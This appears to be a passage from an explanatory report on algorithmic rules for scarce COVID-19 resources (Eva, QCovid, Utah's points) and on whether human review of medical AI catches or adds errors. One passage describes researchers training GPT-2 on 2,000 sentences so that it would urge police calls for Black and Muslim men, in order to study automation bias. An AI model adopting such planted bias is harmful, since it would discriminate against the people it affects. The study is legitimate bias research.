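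Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving the travellers' country and region of origin, age group, gender, date and point of entry, and destination in Greece. Eva sorted travellers into types, at first by country alone, and used the previous two weeks of test results to estimate what share of each type was infected.

That estimate is harder than it sounds, because only about 0.2% of travellers were infected. If Greece had tested 50 people from a small country and one was positive, the raw rate would be 2%, ten times the usual level, on the strength of a single case. Eva therefore mixed each country's own rate with the average across all types:

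estimate = (S × average rate + n × country's own rate) ÷ (S + n)

Here n is the number of people tested from that country, and S, which the team calculated from the data, sets how much weight the average gets. Suppose S is 200 and the average is 0.2%. The small country's estimate then falls from 2% to 0.56%. A country with 100 positives among 5,000 tests also has a raw rate of 2%, but its estimate falls only to 1.93%, because the average has little weight against 5,000 tests.

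If a region's results differed clearly from those of the rest of its country, the software gave the region its own type. Madrid, for example, could have a different type from the rest of Spain. The software ran the same check for age and gender but never found enough of a difference to create a type based on either. In practice, a traveller's chance of being tested depended on where they had come from and which port they arrived at.

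#### Known risks and uncertain groups

Eva scored each type of traveller by adding the estimated share infected to a measure of how much one more test would reduce the uncertainty about that share. If it had sent every test to the types with the highest estimates, Greece would have had no recent results for countries with middling estimates after a few days, and an outbreak in one of them would have gone unnoticed. Eva gave out the day's tests one at a time, each to the highest-scoring type that still had untested travellers, while holding some back at ports that were running short.

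Because laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, a country with few past tests would have a high uncertainty score all day, and the software would keep assigning tests to its travellers long after it had assigned enough. Bastani and colleagues solved this by having the software lower the uncertainty score as soon as it assigned a test, as though the expected result had already arrived.

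In the data for 1 September, one country had an estimated 2.89 infections per 1,000 travellers and another about 0.54. Without the correction, Eva would have tested more than half of the arrivals from the safer country and only about 30% from the riskier one. With it, Eva tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

Some officials and experts at first thought testing apparently safe travellers was a waste. The team persuaded them with a chart of each country's estimate and its margin of error, which showed that a country with a wide margin could be dangerous even if its estimate was low. Officials' dashboards then included the same chart, next to one comparing the numbers of tested and untested arrivals for each type of traveller.

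#### What officials could change

The software fixed each day's allocation of tests in the morning, partly because remote ports had unreliable internet connections. Officials did not choose individual travellers to test, but they used the software's estimates to decide where to send mobile testing teams and whether to tighten the travel rules for a country. Epidemiologists advised on the two-week window for old results.

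Officials also chose the network of laboratories. Adding delivery routes between ports and laboratories would help find slightly more infections but cost more, and officials were reluctant or unable to say how many euros finding an infection was worth. The team instead showed them a range of networks, from 31 to 43 routes in one set of examples, with the expected number of infections found under each, and let them choose. Officials did not have to state a value, but their choice still implied a judgment about it, because turning down a larger network meant deciding that finding the extra infections was not worth the added cost.

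The team chose a less sophisticated rule so that officials could predict how it would behave. It tested a popular machine-learning method called gradient boosting on two weeks of real data, then added one invented positive case from one country. The changes in other countries' estimates ranged from an 81% fall to a 504% rise. The country with the 81% fall had started above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss changing its travel rules, and one unrelated traveller's result would have stopped them from considering it. It is hard to see how an official could responsibly approve such a rule in advance. Under Eva's simpler formula, an extra positive case would not noticeably lower any country's estimate as long as there were many types.

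#### The yield

In August and September, Greece's Eva system found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. Later in the season the ratio fell to 1.36. Eva also found roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as many in the peak months as rules that tested travellers in proportion to their country's published cases, deaths or positive tests would have.

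These comparisons are estimates, because Greece never ran the other policies alongside Eva, and they come from a companion paper in *Nature* by the team that built it. The comparison with rules based on published figures is more informative. Those rules would have needed the same forms and databases, so the gain came from learning from the tests at the border.

The gain also looks smaller in absolute terms. Random testing of 16.7% of arrivals would catch about 17 of every 100 infected travellers. Multiplying that by 1.85 gives 31, so about two-thirds of them still entered the country untested. USC Marshall's *A Data-Driven Reopening*, the university's public announcement in July 2020, warned that no screening could find every infected visitor and that contact tracing would have to find the rest.

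A wrong guess usually meant that a traveller had a swab and waited one or two days for the result. That limited harm is a good reason to accept a rule that nobody checks case by case. The estimates also fed into rules for whole countries, where a mistake would affect far more people, and officials kept the decision on those rules.

### QCovid and England's shielding list

England's first shielding list covered people who had one of a set of medical conditions and people added by a doctor. This rule, written by people, left out age, ethnicity and combinations of milder illnesses, so in 2020 the Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, commissioned a model to include them.

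A team led by the University of Oxford built QCovid, a statistical model, by fitting its weights to the past health records of more than eight million people, and tested it on more than two million others. It was one of the few models that Wynants and colleagues judged adequate in their review. It estimates the risk that a person will catch COVID-19 and die of it, using age, sex, ethnicity, weight, neighbourhood deprivation, and many illnesses and treatments. A second version predicts hospital admission, but the government did not use it for the list.

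#### Who set the threshold

The model estimates each person's risk. According to NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, Whitty decided which estimates counted as high in consultation with senior clinicians. Most of the people who died in the Oxford study had been in roughly the top 2% of risk, and they used this finding to set two thresholds: an absolute risk of 0.5% (5 in 1,000) and a relative risk of 10, meaning ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors.

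The two thresholds serve different aims. In an invented example, a 30-year-old woman has a baseline risk of dying of 1 in 100,000, which her illnesses raise 12-fold to 12 in 100,000. A 66-year-old man has a risk of 400 in 100,000, three times the baseline for his age. She passes the relative threshold and joins the list, while he passes neither threshold, although he is 33 times as likely to die. One defence of this result is that the vaccine queue already ran largely by age, so he would soon be called anyway, whereas no other criterion for the queue would have identified her risk. A committee that cared only about saving the most lives might still have put him first.

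#### Missing records

NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, drew the information from seven national datasets, and many records had gaps. The agency filled them on the principle that it was worse to miss someone at risk than to add someone who was not. If a person's ethnicity or sex was missing, the calculation used the one with the highest risk. It used 31, which is in the obese range, for a missing body mass index, and assumed average deprivation if the postcode was missing.

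Simulations of New York's ventilator rule made the opposite choice, treating a missing measurement as normal. Both choices introduce bias. In England, people whose doctors kept poor records were more likely to be added to the list, and NHS Digital accepted that this approach would overestimate the risk for some of them. The Department of Health and Social Care approved it on clinical advice, so an accountable body had at least decided which kind of error to accept.

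The software skipped anyone whom a doctor had already removed from the list or assessed individually as low or medium risk, so the rule could not undo a clinician's earlier judgement about a patient. It also skipped people under 19 or over 100, for whom QCovid was not designed.

#### The enlargement

NHS England approved the tool on 15 February 2021, Pulse Today reported, and told hospitals the next day in a letter, *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021). The list grew by 1.7 million people, according to Wise's *BMJ* news report *Covid-19* (2021). Of these, 820,000 were aged 19 to 69 and received higher priority for vaccination. The rest were over 70 and had already been invited. The University of Edinburgh's *QCovid risk assessment tool now factors in vaccination status* gives a smaller increase of 1.5 million. By the end of the month, the list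 held 3.8 million people, according to NHS England's *Shielding and protecting the most vulnerable*.

NHS Digital added people before doctors checked them, to save time and spare general practitioners (GPs) work. The clearest error involved gestational diabetes, high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy and can go away after the birth. In some women's records, it had the same code as ordinary diabetes. Other records lacked data, and the cautious default values raised those women's scores. So healthy women who had once been pregnant received official letters saying they were at high risk of dying.

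The correction was a second rule. A woman did not need to be on the list, and could ask her GP to remove her, if past gestational diabetes was her only significant condition, her body mass index was between 16 and 41, and a blood test taken since the birth and within the last year did not show diabetes. She would still get her early vaccination. For women who did not meet these criteria, the GP could run an individual version of QCovid with fresh information and discuss the result. The Royal College of General Practitioners drew up a flow chart to help.

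GPs could also see in the records whether a default value had contributed to a patient's score, and they could look up patients who had scored below the threshold. These features made the exceptions route usable, because a doctor who sees that the software used a default weight for a patient knows what to check.

Mulligan's *QCovid® case study* for the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation assessed the model against lessons from the 2020 school-grades algorithm. She found that a clear way to appeal mattered less for QCovid, because shielding was only advice and people could take themselves off the list. That is right for people on the list, but it was also used to decide who was vaccinated early. Someone left off because of an outdated record got no letter to object to, and their best chance of being added was a GP thinking to check.

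She also advised deciding how often to refresh the data, which had not been necessary for the grades algorithm because it was built for a single use. QCovid's estimates of absolute risk came from a period before the new variants and vaccines. *QCovid algorithm*, the public record of the tool from the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital, acknowledges this and recommends using the tool mainly as a guide to relative risk. The national scoring took place once, in February 2021, with the original version. National shielding ended that September, but the list stayed open until 30 June 2022 and still included people added by a model of the pandemic's first year.

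### Points for scarce antibodies and antivirals

In the winter of 2021–22, American states ran short of monoclonal antibodies, infusions that keep people with early COVID-19 out of hospital, after two of the main types proved ineffective against the Omicron variant. Some states decided who could have the remaining doses by using fixed point scores that anyone could add up. Several of these scores included race.

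Utah's risk calculator is the best documented. It gave half a point for each decade of age and one point for being male, Deseret News reported. Illnesses such as diabetes added two points, and lesser ones such as high blood pressure added one. "Non-White race or Hispanic/Latinx ethnicity" added two, according to Fox News. At one stage, an unvaccinated person needed 7.5 points to qualify for treatment and a vaccinated person needed 10, according to Gephardt Daily's *‘Extreme scarcity’ of COVID-19 treatments in Utah leads to new risk assessment*.

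Suppose two unvaccinated 50-year-old men both have diabetes and high blood pressure, and neither gets points for symptoms. Each gets 2.5 points for age, 1 for sex, 2 for diabetes and 1 for high blood pressure, for a total of 6.5. If one is Hispanic and the other white, the Hispanic man gets 2 more points for ethnicity and qualifies with 8.5, while the white man does not qualify.

#### The case for scoring race

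The score's designers gave their reasons in an email, State of Utah's *CSCs for Monoclonal Antibodies* (2021). Among more than 100,000 Utahns who tested positive, they found that people of colour were 35% to 50% more likely to go to hospital, even after adjusting for age, gender, symptoms, chronic illness and geography. Risk scores generally leave out race and gender, and the designers worried that if theirs did too, people of colour would lose out to white patients whose real risk was no higher.

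This is an argument about calibration. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 white patients with 6.5 points would be hospitalized. The figure would then be 81 to 90 among non-white patients of the same age with the same illnesses. A score without race would treat the two groups as equal, so some of the drug would go to people who needed it less. The state also pointed out that nobody qualified automatically by race.

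#### The case against

The Washington Times (2022) reported that America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the former White House aide Stephen Miller, demanded that Utah, Minnesota and New York drop their policies or face legal action for "blatant discrimination." The objection is serious because, when a drug is scarce, giving two points to one patient can mean no treatment for another, and the state would be refusing him partly because of his race. The category is also crude, since it gives the same two points to people from dozens of communities with different incomes, jobs and access to doctors, and none to a poor white patient who shares the disadvantages that probably explain much of the gap.

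Defenders can answer that every item in a risk score is an average. Many men of 50 are healthier than the typical woman of 50, yet men got a point for their sex. The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) noted that neither America First Legal nor the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, who had attacked the policy on air, objected to the point for men. Someone who opposes points for race but accepts them for sex has to explain why race is different. The usual explanation is that governments have so often used race to deny people things that they should not use it to allocate them, even with good statistics.

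Others could accept the use of race in principle and still dispute how many points it added. Two points equalled 40 years of age, which seems a lot for a difference in risk of 35% to 50%. MDCalc's *Utah COVID-19 Risk Score*, an online version of the calculator from February 2022, carries the warning "Not externally validated." An outside test could have shown whether two points was too many.

The designers have the stronger argument about prediction, since leaving out a factor that predicts hospitalisation makes a score less accurate for the people it affects. But a government must also decide which facts about people it is willing to use. Points for living in a poor district would be less divisive, but they might account for only part of the difference, because Utah's gap remained after the adjustment for geography.

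#### The withdrawal

Minnesota acted first, replacing its guidance on 12 January 2022 with a version that prioritized people who were pregnant or had weakened immune systems and did not mention race as a reason for preference, according to Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022). SSM Health, a Catholic hospital system, also removed race from its calculator, according to National Catholic Register's *Catholic Health Care System Removes Race as Factor in Eligibility*.

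Utah followed on 21 January, less than two weeks after Carlson's broadcast. It removed the points for both race and sex, and a spokesman said that both raised "legal concerns." He had earlier told Deseret News that the review had nothing to do with Carlson, and the department also cited the extreme shortage of drugs. The timing suggests that the threat of a lawsuit mattered, but Utah might have removed the points anyway.

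The revised rule, the Utah Department of Health's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022), applies to treatments "while they are a scarce patient care resource." This works as an expiry condition, and works better than a date if supplies are unpredictable, provided that someone is responsible for declaring the shortage over.

### Who could change each rule, and who could see it

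| | Eva | QCovid and the shielding list | Utah's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change the rule | Greek officials with the design team | The Chief Medical Officer for the thresholds, GPs for one patient's entry | The state health department |
| How fast | Estimates changed daily, but the laboratory network was fixed for the summer | One national scoring, with individual corrections at any time | Less than two weeks after the public attack |
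| What people could see | That a form would determine their risk profile, but not their country's estimate | The published model, and a letter if the list included them | The full table of points and their own total |

Eva adapted fastest because its designers had built the changes into the rule. When infections rose in a country, travellers from that country got more tests within days, without a new approval. The dashboards mattered because officials had approved a way of learning, so they had to keep watching its estimates after checking the formula. Travellers could not see the dashboards, and the researchers' published charts replace country names with letters. Penn LDI reports that Bastani later made the code public, but a tourist in August 2020 could not have found out why the family ahead in the queue was not tested.

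Experts could examine QCovid. The Oxford team published the model, and the Office for National Statistics validated it independently. Some of the code came later. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *New technology to help identify those at high risk from COVID-19* told pharmacists to expect it within a month, by which time many people on the enlarged list would have had their invitations. Few patients could have calculated their own score from the published equations, but their GPs could do it for them.

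According to the Utah Department of Health's *COVID 19 Healthcare Provider Letter* (2021), patients in Utah could check their eligibility with an online calculator or by telephone. This openness made the points for race easy to attack. QCovid also adjusted people's risk for ethnicity, and assigned the highest-risk ethnicity to people whose records left it blank, but these adjustments were less visible among the dozens of other terms in its equation. An official who wants to avoid a dispute might conclude that the equation is safer, but it is also harder for patients to correct. A Utah patient with 6.5 points could see exactly why he did not qualify for the drug and tell a doctor that the state had missed his high blood pressure, while a patient in England whose GP had never recorded his kidney disease would have had to guess that there was a list he should be on.

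## When human review improves decisions

Case-by-case human review was impossible for England's shielding list, but a hospital that ranks 300 patients could have someone check each one. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve the output of medical AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that clinicians can reliably catch a complex system's errors while also caring for patients.

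### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a woman has a SOFA score of 9, which puts her in New York's second priority group. Four of the points are for impaired brain function because she did not respond when a nurse examined her, but doctors had sedated her. Without those points, she would score 5 and belong in the first group.

To catch this mistake, a reviewer needs time to open and read the record, which may take several minutes. The reviewer also needs information the score did not use, such as the list of drugs the patient has received, because someone who sees only the 9 has no reason to question it. The reviewer must know that sedation can inflate the score, and must have the authority to override the system without expecting a penalty.

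New York's triage officer decides from the test results alone and so lacks that independent information. Only the treating doctor is likely to notice the sedation, and would have to report it.

A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* similarly lists knowledge of the system, time, authority, and the practical ability to intervene. A reviewer can have the authority to intervene without the practical ability. For example, an officer may be entitled to reverse a ventilator allocation, but doing so will not help if the ventilator is already keeping another patient alive.

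The penalty for an override can be informal. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and risking liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. No rule forbids the override, but accepting the output is easier and safer for the specialist.

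Many reviews meet none of these conditions. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, Knight describes how this happens at large American health insurers. An AI-assisted system may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex ones, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the software records a name and a time. That record is poor evidence that anyone made a judgement. If one person had to approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, each recommendation would get about 29 seconds.

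*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when they do so, what information they have, what power they have to reverse the decisions, and how they record the result. If a hospital cannot specify these details, its reviewers are probably signing off on AI recommendations without properly evaluating them.

### Errors caught and errors introduced

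Even conscientious reviewers can make a system's results less accurate. Suppose a system ranks 300 patients and puts 30 of them in the wrong priority group. One team of reviewers corrects 20% of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct results, which raises the number of errors from 30 to about 38. A better team corrects 60% and wrongly changes 2%, which lowers the number to about 17.

| | No review | Weaker team | Better team |
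|---|---|---|---|
| System errors corrected | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| System errors left | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Correct results wrongly changed | 0 | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| Total errors | 30 | 37.5 | 17.4 |

The weaker team leaves the hospital with more errors than it would have had without review. The team's rate of wrong changes seems low, but it applies to the 270 patients the system ranked correctly, while its 20% correction rate applies to only the 30 ranked incorrectly.

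Review reduces errors when reviewers catch more than they introduce:

share of errors caught × number of errors > share of correct results changed × number of correct results

With 270 correct results and 30 errors, human review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers are more than nine times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. The better team is 30 times as likely, but the weaker team is only four times as likely, so its changes introduce more errors than they fix.

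The required ratio rises as the system improves. If the system is wrong about only 2% of patients, the ratio must exceed 49, and even the better team would do more harm than good. The weaker team helps only if the system is wrong about more than 20% of patients.

In a new epidemic, the patients or the disease could easily change in ways that make the system less accurate. If its errors rose from 30 to 90, the weaker team would correct 18 and introduce 10.5, leaving 82.5. Review by this team, which added errors overall in ordinary times, would now reduce them slightly, so a hospital that tested its review process before the outbreak would have to test it again.

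This count treats every error as equally bad. Swapping two patients with nearly the same prospects does far less harm than denying a ventilator to someone it would have saved. A hospital that can estimate the harm from each kind of error should compare the harm a reviewer prevents with the harm the reviewer causes. That comparison may justify keeping a reviewer who makes many small mistakes but catches the AI's fatal ones.

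### Experiments with bad advice

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers can measure this bias by knowingly giving clinicians bad advice.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether he was Black or white, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

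One group got no advice. The others got advice from GPT-2, an early language model, in either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create the bias. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as to call for police help. Others saw a flag if the model had marked the call for risk of violence, and no flag otherwise.

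The table gives the clinicians' odds of calling the police for one group of men divided by their odds for the other. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Black men compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
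| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two figures for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. If half the clinicians called the police for a white man, odds 1.54 times as high would mean that 61% called the police for a Black man in the same situation. The non-experts' figures were similar, at 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical training did not noticeably protect against the bias.

The wording of the advice made a large difference. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When it displayed a flag instead, their odds did not increase. But flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence on clinicians, reducing the odds ratio from 2.74 to 1.57. A hospital that replaces "do not ventilate" with "high risk of death" would therefore gain some protection against a bad system but might lose some of the benefit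 of a good one.

The calls were invented, and the summaries stated each man's race outright, which may have put participants on their guard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have revealed biases that participants had even without advice.

Seeing why a model reached its answer might help a clinician notice that the reason is bad. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested this with clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. They read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last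 with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations showing which parts of the image had influenced the model did not prevent this drop. On these figures, a hospital would need to be at least 72% sure that its model was standard rather than biased before expecting it to improve accuracy.

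Explanations added little even when the model was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* warns that long-term reliance on AI can weaken clinicians' judgement and practical ability, especially among those still in training. A doctor who has always seen the AI's score first may never learn to rank patients without it. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a system's errors in its third year than in its first month. The hospital would also have fewer people able to take over if it had to switch the system off during a surge.

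### Policies that assume a capable reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that governments have relied on human review without checking whether it works. He examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a nominal reviewer. Fourteen stressed that people must keep their discretion. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

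Most of the evidence he reviews shows people judging algorithms badly. Police in London who checked matches from a facial-recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges did depart from risk scores, but they introduced new errors when they did. They frequently departed from the scores to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were often harsher toward Black defendants.

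Green thinks the task given to reviewers is part of the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves.

Green's doubts about human review are persuasive when the reviewer and the algorithm have the same information. They are weaker at a bedside, where a doctor can see that a patient is sedated but the score does not account for it. Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence gives good reason to doubt that review works by default, but does not show that it cannot work.

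His second objection is that a promise of human review makes people less worried about a bad algorithm. He argues that officials who want frequent overrides because they don't trust a system's predictions should improve the system or stop using it. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of review works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. These requirements would be hard to meet early in an epidemic, so they are better suited to protocols that officials write between emergencies.

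Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Who's really in the loop* (*The Lancet*, 6 June 2026), describing human review of medical AI as "symbolic reassurance". They argue that clinicians' working constraints leave them little room to question an output, and that a single reviewer cannot see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. SOFA's error for Black patients is an example of the second point.

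They also note that clinicians in many poorer countries have too many patients for constant review to be realistic. Their proposals include treating AI as one voice among several in a clinical discussion and giving communities the authority to suspend a harmful system. Those changes would give more people a say, but a group discussion takes even longer than one person's review, and an emergency may not leave time for it.

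### The argument for removing the reviewer

If review can add errors, a hospital might do better without it. The argument goes like this:

1. The purpose of review is to reduce wrong decisions.
2. The system alone makes fewer wrong decisions than the system with a reviewer.
3. A hospital should not keep a safeguard that defeats its own purpose.
4. Therefore the hospital should remove the reviewer.

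The third premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the first two.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026), from *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that on complex reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same systems. This contradicts an old principle of medical informatics, that a person with a computer will do better than either alone. However, many participants in the underlying studies had never used advanced AI, and practice might improve their results. The studies also tested reasoning separately from other medical work, such as examining the patient.

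The premise can also stop being true from one month to the next. A comparison made before an epidemic is a poor guide to a system that has since started to err three times as often. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives the example of an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings.

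Price nevertheless thinks that medicine should depend less on individual reviewers. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he observes that much of the work of governing medical AI falls to the clinician in the room. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports his proposal that, for now, hospitals should give clinicians limited, clearly defined checking duties, with training and support. In the long term, he thinks developers should test systems for use with minimal supervision, including in places with little medical expertise, and experts should audit random samples of the results.

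A random audit can detect a large change quickly. If a system's error rate rises from 10% to 30% of patients, the average number of errors in a sample of 30 rises from three to nine. But the auditors need a reliable way to recognise an error, and an audit after the event cannot help the patients in the sample. Price's approach is therefore easier to accept for a system that ranks patients for follow-up calls than for one that selects who comes off a ventilator.

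### Triage after a disaster

Removing the human reviewer looks most attractive in mass-casualty triage, because a medic checking a machine's ranking is not treating patients. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has recently run large tests in this setting.

The final of DARPA's three-year Triage Challenge took place in Texas from 5 to 13 November 2026. About 500 volunteers with artificial wounds played the casualties. Each semifinal scenario had 34 casualties and lasted 25 minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. In that time, two medics have less than 90 seconds per casualty, including search time.

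RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won $1.5 million in a DARPA triage competition with drones and robot dogs that look for casualties and measure their pulse and breathing from a distance. Software then estimates each person's evacuation priority. Coloured markers appear on the medics' tablets, and the medics decide whom to treat or evacuate first (Herschbach, *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, 2026). Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that medics with robots found every casualty, while those without them found about half. The team also identified three people who seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding, according to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*.

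This is impressive evidence for giving medics robots, but not for removing the medics. The comparison was with two medics working alone, and nobody measured how patients would have fared if the robots' ranking had taken effect without a person involved. Much of the gain also came from finding people rather than ranking them. Operators controlled the robots manually for almost 40% of each run. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who manages the programme, cautioned that the teams had trained their models mostly in simulations and still had to test them on data from real trauma patients.

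Medics at the scene can also review some rankings quickly, since a medic who reaches a casualty marked as urgent will see within seconds whether the marker is roughly right. Nobody goes to the people marked as least urgent, so a mistaken low ranking is the most likely to go uncorrected. RoboScout's machines kept returning to casualties after the medics arrived, which could correct some of these mistakes. It would also make sense to send the first free medic to a few people at the bottom of the list.

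### When the disagreement is about values

The argument's first premise, that review exists to reduce wrong decisions, assumes that everyone agrees which decisions are wrong. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for comparing AI decision-makers, gives an example where people might disagree. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. A standard language model treats the thief first because he needs help most. The same model, set to give weight to moral merit, treats the other person first. The two versions assess the injuries the same way and differ only in the criterion they use to decide who is treated first.

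DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people will delegate choices like this to an AI system aligned with their priorities. DARPA (2022) planned a first phase on triage in small military units and a second on mass-casualty events. The second phase, which began in April 2025, has extended the work to cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors.

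In Kitware's system, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects a given attribute, and a calculation picks the option closest to a particular person's profile, so the model does not choose a patient directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating the thief scores 0.1 for attention to merit and treating the other person scores 0.8. The system would pick the other person for a medic whose own score is 0.9 and the thief for a medic whose score is 0.2.

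The programme's evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, studied 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They first measured each participant's attention to patients' moral responsibility, preference for their own unit, concern for their own safety, and willingness to leave a patient to search for others. Participants then saw decisions by several AI systems, some close to their own priorities and some far from them, and rated how much they trusted each one.

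Participants trusted systems more when the systems' choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a system matched to them and an unmatched one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time, which is Kitware's target for the second phase. Both options were AI, so this result does not show that medics would choose a machine over a colleague. It also measures willingness to delegate, and a medic might delegate to a system that makes poor decisions.

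Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials with military medics in October 2025. Participants judged whether they would delegate to another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design but gives no results.

Matching a system's values to its reviewer's could make review less effective. A medic who shares the system's priorities has less reason to check its choices and may miss a factual error. In a public hospital, matching would also make a patient's place in the queue depend on whose values the software had copied for that shift, which published triage protocols exist partly to prevent. Some of the attributes, such as a preference for one's own group, would also be unacceptable in a public hospital.

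Disagreement about values is therefore a good reason to keep people in charge of the allocation criterion, but a weaker reason to have someone review every case. An officer who moves the thief down the list for being a thief has replaced the hospital's criterion with a personal one. If the protocol doesn't include merit and the officer thinks it should, it is better to follow the protocol and raise the issue with the committee that wrote it. Once the committee has settled the criterion, the hospital can use it to count errors and test whether review reduces them.

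### Designs that help

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output. A triage officer would read the record, assign a priority, and only then see the system's ranking. If the two differed, the officer would review the case again. Green cites experiments in which people working with algorithms got better results when they made a preliminary decision first. The hospital can also record and compare the officer's first answer, the system's answer and the final decision to see which was right most often.

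Human review takes time. At three minutes each, 300 patients would take an officer 15 hours. A hospital can reduce this by sending reviewers only the cases with uncertain results. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system for prostate scans that passes uncertain cases to manual review. Its users can also send a radiologist any scan with poor image quality or a result that doesn't fit, and record the reason.

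Suppose the system in the earlier example marks 60 of the 300 patients as uncertain, and these include 20 of its 30 errors. If the weaker team, which catches 20% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct results, reviewed only those 60, it would correct four errors and introduce two. That would leave 28 errors, compared with 37.5 when it reviews everyone. The better team would leave 18.8, slightly more than the 17.4 it leaves when it reviews everyone, but it would review only a fifth as many patients. Either team might also review more accurately, because it would have more time for each patient.

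Sending uncertain cases to human review works only if those are the cases the system is likely to get wrong. If it gives confident but wrong scores to a whole group of patients, none of them will be reviewed. The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of the confident cases and let any treating doctor request a review.

It also needs to record each override, the reason for it and what happened next. The number of overrides alone is little evidence of whether review improves decisions. In the example with 300 patients, the weaker team changed 19.5 results (6.5%) and the better team changed 23.4 (7.8%), but about 31% of the weaker team's changes were correct, compared with 77% of the better team's. A manager who demanded more overrides as proof of independence could easily make decisions worse.

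Hospitals often cannot tell from a patient's outcome whether a reviewer was right to override an AI recommendation about a ventilator. They can partly address this by mixing test cases with known mistakes, such as a score calculated from another patient's blood results, into the cases under review and counting how many mistakes the reviewers catch. The test cases must not affect any real patient's treatment.

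Requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override may discourage good changes as well as careless ones. Green lists both requirements among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Choosing from a short list of reasons would take a tired officer less effort than writing one out, and would still show patterns in the overrides. Knight recommends treating repeated reversals of the same kind as a sign that the rule, the data or the model needs to change. For instance, if officers keep overriding the score for sedated patients, the hospital should change how it scores them.

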